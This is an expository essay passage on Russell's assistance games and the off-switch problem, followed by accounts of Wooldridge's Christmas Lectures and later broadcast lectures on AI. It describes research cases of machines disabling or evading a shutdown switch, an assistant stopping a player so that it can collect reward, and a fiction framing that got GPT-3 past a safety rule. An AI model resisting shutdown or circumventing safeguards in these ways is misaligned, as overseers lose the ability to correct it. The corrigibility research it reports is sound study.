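If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit on *e* falls to 0.05. In general, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot does better by deferring only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

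| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless owner | Gain from deferring | Owner's error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

The machine's incentive to defer shrinks as it grows more confident, and a machine that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. People would sometimes want a machine not to defer. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

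The paper uses a more realistic kind of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is σ²*r* − |μ|*c*. Here *c* is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and *r* measures how much more readily the person allows an action as it gets better. The gain is larger when the machine is more uncertain or the person is more discerning.

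Engineers can't simply build a machine that stays very uncertain, because it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions.

### Machines that are sure of the wrong thing

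People most need the off switch when a machine is confident but wrong. If machines were confident only when they were right, none of this would matter much. The owner of a robot that is 99 per cent sure, and right 99 per cent of the time, loses very little when it acts without asking.

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it could elsewhere, and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this problem fully updated deference and made it its main objection to Russell's programme. Once a machine has learned everything it can from watching people, it learns nothing new from their objections. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games,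 And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is.

If the machine has learned people's preferences correctly, it will do what they want and they won't need the switch. The objection therefore depends on the machine having learned something false that no further evidence would correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how little it takes. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

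In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows which, and tells the machine what to do. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the person's instructions, but 2 and 54 are both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

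The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of games, and a loss of 50 in each of those lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95 per cent yield at most 2 each, which raises the average by at most 1.9. So the person loses on average, however well they play, and an off switch makes no difference because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Carey then supposed that the machine's code forced it to shut down on command. The person could now ask for the safe action every time, switch off any machine that took the risky one, and get an average payoff of 0.9. But if a faulty machine could avoid the point at which the switch worked, it did, and the losses returned. Carey also tried giving the machine a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to get by carrying on. This worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced the machine's reward, but failed if avoiding it brought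 even a tiny benefit.

Carey argued that a shutdown switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right, because it is needed when everything else has failed. He wanted a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify, and thought such a system quite feasible within Russell's framework.

Later work has taken up both parts of this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result requires a description of the world that leaves out the machine itself and the shutdown signal. Its own method changes the machine's goal so that it accepts shutdown even when its model of the world includes both. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee everything people want from a shutdown switch if the machine can also rewrite its own rewards. It proposes several separate scores in strict order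 of priority, so the machine considers its task only after satisfying the safety scores. This comes close to the fixed rules Russell criticised in Asimov, though these cover only a few things, such as the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to Russell and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown.

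Russell wrote in his essay that a robot solving an assistance game can be shown to leave people no worse off "under certain assumptions" about its prior, so he had not promised that the theory would hold despite errors like Carey's. One of these assumptions concerns the prior's support, the set of preferences with nonzero probability. If a person's real preferences are outside that set, the robot will not learn them from any amount of evidence.

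Making the set large enough is hard. Slate Star Codex cited an example from *Human Compatible* in which a robot has excellent evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at only 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that gave no probability to her valuation depending on the day could never discover this. One that allowed for every conceivable pattern would learn only what a paperclip was worth to her in her bedroom at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January. Russell conceded in the book that there was "no working example" of a machine that solves this, though he thought the general idea fitted within current machine learning. The reviewer found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

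A machine can be impossible to correct even when its prior includes the truth. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) described a person and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. The robot doesn't know which shape the person wants. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move towards the shape she wants, but also one of two equally good moves towards the other shape. If the robot's probability for the right shape is *b*, seeing her place the side block raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is below one half whenever *b* is below one third. So if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it builds the wrong shape whatever she does.

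The robot makes this mistake because it interprets each of her moves as if she were building alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac gave it a better model, in which she chooses moves partly to show the robot what she wants. The side block then becomes a clear signal, and the robot is open to correction after one move. They proved that this works in exactly those games where each goal has a move that distinguishes it from the others. The lesson is the same as in the paperclips and staples example, but here the person's control over the result depends on it.

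### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. That is an odd assumption for a theory about machines more capable than people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops it.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant obtains some code and, unlike her, can tell whether it is old or modern. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely. Running old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running modern code is worth +5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer.

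If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. She then gets 0 in both version 1.0 cases, and on version 2.0 she gets −1 for old code and +5 for modern code, an average of 1. They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. Old code then gives +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code gives 0 and +5, an average of 7/4. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, even though its only goal is to serve her. When it does ask, she can infer that the code is modern.

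Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person better information never lowers the best achievable reward, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average reward rises from 1 to 4/3. When the assistant can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can, in some games, turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. An assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it knows.

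In these games, the assistant's choice not to ask is right by the person's own standards, and she would agree to the arrangement beforehand. But she loses a check on the assistant, because when code runs without her permission, she can't tell whether the assistant is following the best plan or has an error like the one in Carey's example.

### Many people with different preferences

Assistance games become harder when a machine serves many people, because they may have reason to mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch, Russell and colleagues (2020) related this problem to Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory. Under Gibbard's theorem, roughly, any method of choosing among three or more outcomes sometimes gives somebody a reason to misrepresent what they want, unless one person dictates the result. A robot that learns from behaviour has the same problem,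 since people who know it is watching can behave misleadingly.

Fickinger and colleagues showed how to avoid the theorem in games where people first do some work for their own benefit and the robot then acts to increase everyone's total reward. People who pretend to have other preferences lose out, because they do work that benefits them less. If they earn a large enough share of their reward through their own efforts, honesty is their best strategy. However, a very capable machine would do most of the work. In the office-supplies example, the robot makes at least 90 items and the person makes two, so she would lose almost nothing by lying.

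Critics have often asked Russell whose values he would put into the machine. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell would put in nobody's. The machine would learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions if necessary, which Russell thought reasonable when Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. A machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would then respect different cultures automatically, because it would follow a group's preferences when an action affected only that group. Russell said that conflicting preferences require trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God makes the choice.

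That answers the charge that he wants to impose his own values, but adding up utilities is a controversial way of making those trade-offs. It requires a common scale for comparing one person's pleasure with another's pain. In his essay, Russell listed this among the unsolved problems, along with what to do about people who enjoy others' suffering and people who mainly want to have more than their neighbours. He also asked which version of a single person the machine should serve, since someone's preferences in 2035 may differ from those they had in 2022.

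### Building assistance games at scale

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with no more than about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game, set in the video game Minecraft. An assistant that cannot see the plan for a house, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, helps a player build it. Russell was again a co-author.

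A standard trial-and-error learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero, the team's own method, trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the player's next moves. During training it uses these predictions to look ahead, much as DeepMind's game-playing programs do. With a simulated player, it cut the building actions the player needed from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant that the team trained to imitate an expert helper saved the player only about four actions.

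Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others as well.

Russell had said that a machine must allow for how people actually think, and the experiment supports this. Simulated players that chose nearly perfect moves predicted real players poorly. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of recorded games from just five people. In some early tests, the team rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which made learning easier. But they warned that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

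In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, (2026) gave the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play a repeated assistance game well. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant earn at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held belief about the difficulty of computation is false. Many games may go better than this worst case. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after each round, and neither is likely in an ordinary household.

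Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying the approach to language models. Developers commonly train these models to produce answers that people rate highly. This can reward an answer for looking good, and it gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward would depend on the user's real goal, so asking a clarifying question could earn the model a higher reward.

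*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) puts a version of this into practice without any new training. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and give each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much that answer would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for interrupting the user. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once. The off-switch game has no such penalty, but the same calculation applies there. When the household robot is 95 per cent sure, her answer is worth at most 0.5, so it shouldn't ask if the penalty for interrupting her is greater than that.

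On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model that the test's developers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than a system that always asked. Another language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show how real people would react to the questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that it was better to act first, which makes sense for answering a question but not for anything irreversible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they respond. The more these models reasoned, the fewer clarifying questions they asked.

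## What Michael Wooldridge showed in the 2023 Christmas Lectures

BBC Four broadcast Wooldridge's three lectures, *The Truth about AI*, on consecutive evenings from 26 December 2023. Each ran for just under an hour. The Open University co-produced the series for the first time, and the theatre audience was all schoolchildren, according to the Open University's *Watch this year’s Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*. Summaries by the Royal Institution and some of the guests describe what viewers saw but quote very little of what Wooldridge said on air. He gave his own views in interviews around the time of the broadcasts and in a Turing Lecture, a public talk at the Royal Institution the same month.

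In BBC Science Focus' *‘Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?’*, Wooldridge recalled the production team telling him that tradition called for an explosion and a dog. His own aim was to demystify AI. In Lab News' *Looking under the hood of AI*, he said that anyone who looks at how AI works finds a tool, like a calculator or a laptop, and that this makes its rapid progress less daunting.

### Programme 1: "How to build an intelligent machine"

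The series began with Ai-Da, a robot with a realistic human face, painting Wooldridge's portrait. Ai-Da Robot's *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* describes Ai-Da as the first robot of its kind to take part. The audience also played the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's version, a judge types questions to an unseen person or machine and tries to work out from the answers which it is. Turing thought that if the judge can't reliably tell, people should accept that the machine has something like human intelligence.

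Wooldridge told BBC Science Focus beforehand that he didn't know how the game would turn out. Until a year or two earlier, no program could realistically have passed. But he did not accept that a program that gives convincing answers must have a mind, and much of the rest of the programme was about how a machine can produce such answers without one.

Wooldridge started with the brain, showing living nerve cells (neurons) in action and explaining how they inspired artificial neural networks. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and sends its own if it detects the pattern it responds to. Smith reported in *The Truth about AI* (2024) that a demonstration used liquid to represent a simple network that sorts things into classes. When the liquid filled a container, it activated a "neuron".

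A made-up example with the same sort of apparatus shows how a network learns. Suppose a tank is used to identify penguins. Three pipes carry water into it, one for feathers, one for swimming and one for flying. For each animal, the operator opens the pipes that apply. If the tank receives 10 litres or more, it tips over, which means "penguin". At first, every pipe delivers 6 litres.

The operator tries a penguin and a duck in turn. If the answer is right, the operator leaves the pipes alone. If it is wrong, the operator adds 5 litres to the setting of every pipe that was open if the tank should have tipped, or subtracts 5 litres if it shouldn't have. A pipe with a negative setting drains water from the tank.

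| Animal | Water in the tank | Answer | Pipe settings afterwards (feathers, swims, flies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 6 + 6 = 12 | Penguin (right) | 6, 6, 6 |
| Duck | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | Penguin (wrong) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Penguin | 1 + 1 = 2 | Not a penguin (wrong) | 6, 6, 1 |
| Duck | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 | Penguin (wrong) | 1, 1, −4 |
| Penguin | 1 + 1 = 2 | Not a penguin (wrong) | 6, 6, −4 |
| Duck | 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 | Not a penguin (right) | 6, 6, −4 |
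| Penguin | 6 + 6 = 12 | Penguin (right) | 6, 6, −4 |

Everything the tank has learned about penguins is in three numbers, one for each pipe. Ducks and penguins both have feathers and swim, so the changes to those two pipes' numbers cancel out. Only the duck opens the flying pipe, so that pipe's number only ever goes down. This happens without anyone telling the operator that flying is the difference between the two birds.

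The same settings work for some animals that were not among the examples. A goldfish adds 6 litres and a sparrow adds 2, so neither tips the tank. But the flightless cormorant of the Galápagos Islands has feathers, swims and can't fly, so it adds 12 litres and is misclassified as a penguin.

A network that recognises faces works on the same principle but has many layers of neurons, each taking its signals from the layer before. In his Turing Lecture, transcribed on VoiceTube, Wooldridge described a neuron that detects whether a single dot in a photograph is red. A neuron in the next layer might check whether most of the neurons connected to it have detected red. Training such a network means giving it a picture of Turing with the words "Alan Turing" and adjusting the connections until the network produces those words from the picture.

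With so many layers, it is no longer obvious which connections caused a wrong answer. The computer therefore works backwards from the answer to the first layer, calculating for each connection how the error would change if that connection were slightly stronger. It then changes every connection a little in the direction that reduces the error. Computer scientists call this back-propagation, and a primer by Askitas pairs it with "feed forward", the ordinary calculation from input to answer. Wooldridge told his audience that the mathematics was not very hard, but that training a large network took an enormous amount of it.

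The programme also showed drones learning to recognise structures in the lecture theatre and fly through them. It then explained large language models such as ChatGPT. In the Turing Lecture, Wooldridge compared them with the software on his phone that suggests the next word. When he types "I'm going to be" in a message to his wife, it suggests "late" or "in the pub", based on his earlier messages. GPT-3 did the same thing on a far larger scale. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with three in the penguin tank, and was trained on about 500 billion words. He said that someone reading 1,000 words an hour would need more than a thousand years to get through that text, though the actual figure is about 57,000 years of reading without a break.

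The programme ended with the question of whether AI might one day let people understand other animals. One guest was Tom Mustill, a biologist and film-maker working with a project that aims to translate whale sounds. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 1/3* also lists contributors from the National Health Service, Google and the AI company Cohere.

### Programme 2: "My AI life"

The traditional dog, Freya, appeared in the second programme to help explain reinforcement learning. A trainer can't tell a dog what to do in words, but can give it a treat when it does roughly the right thing, and the dog then does that more often. Similarly, a game-playing program plays many games, and its training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Unlike the penguin tank, the program isn't given the right answer after every attempt. The only feedback may be a win at the end of the game, and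 the training then has to determine which moves contributed to it.

According to the Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 2/3*, the guests for this part included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind built AlphaGo, and Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI, whose work involved the racing game Gran Turismo. Wooldridge chose games partly because children play them without noticing how much AI they contain. The Royal Institution's summary presents rewarding an AI for success as a simple method with spectacular results. Russell had warned about this method because, outside games, the reward may not match what people want.

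Much of the programme dealt with medicine. Wooldridge showed AI tools for planning cancer treatment and monitoring Parkinson's disease, and he talked to members of the AlphaFold team at DeepMind. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a complicated shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Wooldridge told Lab News that this was the most striking use of AI in health he had come across, and that it would save lives.

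The artist Eric Drass then made a picture with the audience to show how image generators work. Wooldridge asked whether its creator was the AI, the person who set it to work, or the artists whose pictures it had learned from. He has a personal interest in the question, because for a time the first search result for his textbook was a pirated copy. In the Turing Lecture, he imagined the Beatles releasing their first album after years of work in Hamburg and finding the internet full of convincing imitations the next day.

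### Programme 3: "The future of AI: dream or a nightmare?"

The last programme dealt with the dangers of AI. According to the Royal Institution's summary, progress in AI has raised fears, "some justified, others not". Wooldridge discussed several of these fears with ten guests, including Russell.

He began with a ride in a driverless car. One of the guests was Paul Newman of Oxa, an Oxford company that makes software for such cars. The programme covered how the car perceives the road and improves with practice. According to the programme, many AI researchers expect the streets to become much safer without human drivers. It then covered bias and how to avoid AI that favours people who resemble its creators, which the Royal Institution called a very real danger. Wooldridge explained in the Turing Lecture that most training text came from North America, so the models absorb North American culture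 and norms and serve people elsewhere less well.

#### Fake news and faked faces

The programme covered fake news and the online echo chambers in which recommendation algorithms can encourage extreme views. Russell had used the same algorithms to introduce the control problem. The summary describes them as a danger to public debate and doesn't connect them with machines that pursue the wrong objective.

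Vian Bakir, who studies disinformation at Bangor University, talked to Wooldridge in this part. Britain, the United States and India were due to hold elections in 2024, and the producers asked her to choose the main problem that AI posed for politics. Bakir's *Televised Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2023* gives the section's length as ten minutes and mentions that the teenagers' parents were watching from the rooms next door.

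Wooldridge demonstrated a deepfake, a video or recording in which AI imitates a real person, and asked whether people could still trust what they see. The guests included Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford, who works on face analysis, and Alisa Patotskaya of Immersive Fox, which makes AI video. The subject suited television because viewers could judge the fake for themselves.

#### Weapons and survival

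According to the Royal Institution, the programme first presented superintelligent AI as a possible source of radical solutions to problems such as climate change, then warned that people need to think carefully about what they let AI control. It asked whether AI in charge of weapons could start a war by accident and so threaten human survival. The guests included Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, who writes about the ethics of military technology.

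This danger is different from the one in Russell's London lecture. In the programme's example, people choose to put AI in charge of weapons, and they could choose not to. In Russell's, people give a machine a harmless-sounding job, and it takes control because that helps it do the job. Careful decisions about what to hand over would prevent the danger in the programme, but they would help with Russell's only if people could tell in advance which jobs were safe.

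Wooldridge told Lab News that the third lecture would focus on human responsibility. He said that if an AI system harms somebody, the person who deployed it is at fault, not the AI. That is a sensible rule for companies tempted to blame their software. It is harder to apply to the weapons Russell described in Manchester, because the person who launches one doesn't know whom it will attack. One could reply that the person is at fault for launching it without knowing.

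Loss of control can't have taken up much of the programme. Bakir's section took about ten of the 59 minutes. If the other topics in the summary got equal shares of the rest, superintelligence, weapons and survival together had about eight to ten minutes. This is a rough estimate, and Russell may have said a good deal in a short time. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 3/3* thanks him and the other nine guests but doesn't say what he talked about. Even on a generous estimate, viewers heard much less about the control problem than Russell's radio audience had.

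#### The robot dog

Towards the end, Wooldridge asked the audience how they felt about kicking a robot dog. Many people dislike seeing someone kick one, even though it has no feelings, and the question makes them notice that a machine's appearance influences how they treat it. The guests who work with robots included Maurice Fallon and Perla Maiolino of Oxford.

Wooldridge had told BBC Science Focus that he swears at his spreadsheet most days and sees nothing wrong with that, or with swearing at ChatGPT. He said that abusing a robot with a human head and eyes would feel uncomfortable because it comes closer to abusing a person, and concluded that nobody should ever present AI as if it were human. That makes it a little odd that his series opened with Ai-Da, a humanoid robot.

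The final question was whether AI can ever truly be like people. Wooldridge had discussed consciousness at length in the Turing Lecture, partly because of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient. Wooldridge thought Lemoine was wrong in more ways than he could list. He asked the audience to imagine leaving a conversation with ChatGPT for a two-week holiday. When they return, the cursor is still blinking in the same place. The program hasn't been bored or wondered where they went, because it hasn't been doing anything.

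He also used a test from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who said that something is conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. Wooldridge thought there was nothing it was like to be ChatGPT, which had never experienced the world. He admitted that nobody understands how the brain produces consciousness, which makes it hard to be certain about any other system. The holiday example shows only that nothing happens between messages, so someone could accept everything Wooldridge said about the cursor and still think that a program might have experiences while it is working on an answer.

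### Why Wooldridge doubted that AI would take over

Two weeks before the broadcasts, Wooldridge dismissed talk of existential risk in an interview with the publisher Elsevier (Evans, *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, 2023). He said nobody had ever given him "a plausible scenario" for it, and that people need not worry about ChatGPT crawling out of the computer. He also complained that the subject can "suck all the air out of the room", leaving no space to discuss harms that AI was already causing.

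His main reason was how language models work. "There is no mind there," he said in the Turing Lecture. The network was predicting the likeliest next words, and he compared it to a glorified autocomplete. An early language model had generated the claim that he began his degree at Cambridge. He had actually gone to Wolverhampton Polytechnic, but the model had been trained on thousands of biographies of Oxford and Cambridge professors and filled the gap with a typical detail. He considered such mistakes dangerous because they were plausible, whereas nobody would have believed that he had studied in Uzbekistan.

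Wooldridge most wanted the audience to remember a video from inside a Tesla. The car's screen showed a stream of stop signs flying towards it along an open road. The car was following a lorry carrying stop signs, a situation that had never appeared in its training data. It made the same kind of mistake as the penguin tank made with the cormorant. He used the video to show that neural networks do badly in situations unlike those they have learned from.

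These are good reasons to distrust a chatbot's answers. They are weaker objections to Russell's argument, which doesn't require a machine to have a mind. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with no more inner life than ChatGPT has. Wooldridge's point about unfamiliar situations is more relevant, since a machine that took over would have to cope with many of them, but it depends on neural networks continuing to fail in such situations.

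Wooldridge had noticed that the autocomplete explanation was incomplete. Told that Tom was three inches taller than Dick and Dick two inches taller than Harry, GPT-3 could work out that Tom was five inches taller than Harry. Its developers had not trained it to do that, and Wooldridge asked where the ability had come from. The same model wrongly placed the invention of cars before that of ships. He called its arrival in 2020 a step change and said that it had turned philosophical questions into experiments. Although he was sure what the models were doing, he was unsure what they might turn out to be able to do, so it is difficult to rule out much.

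#### Four kinds of general AI

He was also more specific about general-purpose AI than a plain "sceptic" would be. In the Turing Lecture he distinguished four versions, and put them at different distances:

- A machine that can do anything a person can, including physical work, was not close. A colleague had told him that the first company to build a robot that could load a dishwasher safely and reliably would be worth a trillion dollars, and that it wouldn't happen soon.
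- A machine that can do any purely mental task was much closer than it had been four years earlier.
- A machine that can do any task in written language was, he thought intuitively, not far off.
- A language model that calls on specialist programs for the jobs it does badly was likely within a couple of years.

The limits of robotics held back only the first of these. The control problem could arise with the second, because a machine without hands can still spend money and send messages.

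When an audience member asked whether AI could become superhuman, Wooldridge explained the idea of the singularity, in which an AI as intelligent as people improves its own code, becomes a little more intelligent than they are, and may then be out of control. Some of his colleagues thought this was science fiction, while others thought it plausible enough to prepare for. Wooldridge said it was "simply good sense" to take the issue seriously and think about how to reduce the danger. One way was to design AI to be helpful to people by nature, which is close to Russell's proposal. He added that big problems remained before anyone got that far, and that he wasn't sure his answer was entirely reassuring.

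He said this in the same month that he told Elsevier he had never heard a plausible scenario. The two remarks are compatible, because someone can think a danger worth studying without finding any particular account of it convincing, especially if the danger is distant. HowTheLightGetsIn's *Michael Wooldridge* quotes him, without a date, as saying that nobody knew of a path from present AI technology to the singularity, which fits this reading. But a reader who saw the interview and not the lecture would probably think him more dismissive than he was.

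### The harms Wooldridge took seriously

Wooldridge told BBC Science Focus that he hoped to show "there's nothing to be afraid of with AI". He told Elsevier that people would die because companies released products without proper safeguards. His example was a teenager with worrying symptoms who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot and gets bad advice. A responsible company would try to block such questions, but users could get round the block, and other companies would not bother.

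Wooldridge told the Turing Lecture audience how easily people can get around an AI model's safeguards. In 2020, he said, someone asked GPT-3 for a foolproof way to murder his wife, and it offered five. OpenAI added a rule to stop it. A couple of weeks later, someone else said he was writing a novel whose main character wanted to murder his wife, and GPT-3 gave him five methods. Wooldridge compared these safeguards to sticking gaffer tape on an engine.

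Most of Wooldridge's worries were about people misusing AI. "I don't worry about Chat GPT doing bad things," he told Lab News, but he did worry about people using it to do bad things. He was concerned that models without any safeguards would spread until nobody could control them, a possibility that the British government called the Wild West. He wanted social media companies to do more to stop obvious falsehoods, even though critics would accuse them of limiting free speech. He looked to the agreements on land mines as a model for international rules on AI. Russell had used the same agreements as one of his precedents for autonomous weapons.

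Wooldridge also worried about work, less because of unemployment than because of how employers might use AI. According to Fox News' *Voters address concerns surrounding artificial intelligence*, he told the Guardian in 2023 that he was not losing sleep over the growth of AI but was concerned that it could become a hellish boss, watching everything an employee did. The Royal Institution had also listed the idea of machines as bosses among the subjects of the series.

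Wooldridge was relaxed about AI and school homework. In the 1970s people had feared that pocket calculators would stop children learning arithmetic, but mathematics survived. He expected AI to become another such tool, though he wouldn't yet trust it to do the marking. The comparison is less helpful for his larger worries, because AI can give a confident wrong answer to someone who asks about a lump, a risk that calculators didn't pose.

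### Wooldridge's views in 2025 and 2026

Wooldridge's next major public lecture had a sharper title, "This is not the AI we were promised". AISB (2025), a British society for AI research, announced it in November 2025, and he gave it at the Royal Society on 18 February 2026 as the winner of the Michael Faraday Prize.

Films and much early research promised AI that was remorselessly logical. The abstract in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) described the real systems as remarkable but hopelessly inconsistent and comically suggestible. They could not tell what was true or recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Wooldridge told the audience that this was not a critique of AI and that he found the systems "quite marvellously weird", according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). They could do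 things most people cannot and still fail in ways that nobody predicted.

Wooldridge compared language models with what he called algorithmic intelligence, in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem, as a route-finding program does. Language models match patterns in vast amounts of data, and he argued that they fall short of rational intelligence even when they resemble a mind. They contradicted themselves, had trouble revising their beliefs when given new information, and had no body or awareness of time.

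This inconsistency bears on Russell's argument more directly than the claim that the machines have no mind. Russell's standard model describes a machine that consistently pursues one objective, while the machines Wooldridge described do hardly anything consistently. If anyone can talk a system out of its goal, it seems unlikely to defend that goal against humanity. But anyone could also talk it out of its safety instructions, and its developers have good commercial reasons to make it more consistent.

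Wooldridge later became more alarmed about accidents. In March 2026 he predicted a major AI disaster, according to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026). His examples were a software update that makes driverless vehicles kill people and an AI-driven breach of an airline's systems. He expected such a disaster because companies were rushing products to market, and he thought it could destroy public trust and derail the industry.

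Wooldridge can therefore fairly be called a sceptic about what AI is and about machines taking over, but not about what AI can do for science and medicine. The word is also misleading about harm, since he has predicted deaths from AI more than once. Russell told his Newcastle audience that the cost of a disaster would give companies a reason to build AI safely, though he also acknowledged the pressure to be first. Wooldridge thought that pressure would outweigh the incentive to be safe.

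## AI in later broadcast lectures, 2023 to 2026

No computer scientist has given the Reith Lectures since Stuart Russell. The lecturers who have discussed AI since then are Ben Ansell, a political scientist, and Rutger Bregman, a historian. Both could assume that listeners had heard of chatbots, and they treated AI as part of a larger political or moral problem.

### Ben Ansell on democracy

Ansell gave the 2023 Reith Lectures, *Our Democratic Future*, shortly before Wooldridge's Christmas Lectures. The University of Oxford's *Professor Ben Ansell named BBC Radio 4's 2023 Reith Lecturer* (2023) lists lectures on democracy in London, security in Berlin, solidarity in Sunderland and prosperity in Atlanta. RadioToday's *BBC Radio 4 Reith lecturer announced as Ben Ansell for 2023* lists AI among the challenges to democracies, along with polarisation, climate change and global security.

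In London, Ansell asked whether established democracies were at risk of breaking down and how well they could withstand pressures including AI, according to BBC Radio 4's *The Future of Democracy*. In Berlin, he discussed security technologies, from facial recognition to autonomous weapons. According to the programme notes for the BBC's *The Future of Security*, he suggested how to develop technologies powerful enough to protect people without exploiting them.

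That is a question about control, but a different one from Stuart Russell's. If a government uses facial recognition to track its critics, the system is doing what its operators want. A better-designed objective wouldn't help, because the problem is who the operators are.

The BBC's summary of the Sunderland lecture mentions technologies that enrich a small elite, and bespoke healthcare and benefits that might weaken people's commitment to looking after one another. One of the remedies Ansell assessed was a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Stuart Russell had also arrived at redistribution in his Edinburgh lecture, though he started from the prospect of machines that could do nearly every job.

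None of Ansell's four lectures was mainly about AI, but the series' podcast feed carried an episode of another BBC programme, *The Global Story*, on how AI could upend the many elections of 2024.

### Rutger Bregman at Stanford

Bregman, a Dutch writer whose books include *Utopia for Realists* and *Humankind*, came closer to making AI his subject in his 2025 series, *Moral Revolution*. He recorded the last of its four lectures on 11 November at Stanford University's business school, in Silicon Valley. Anyone could attend, according to *2025 BBC Reith Lecture* (2025), a notice from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, which co-hosted the event. The BBC's 57-minute recording, *Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine* (2025), is dated 16 December.

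In his first three lectures, Bregman had criticised dishonest elites, described the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes, and drawn up a plan for a similar movement today. The BBC listed a universal basic income, fairer taxation and regulation of technology among his proposals.

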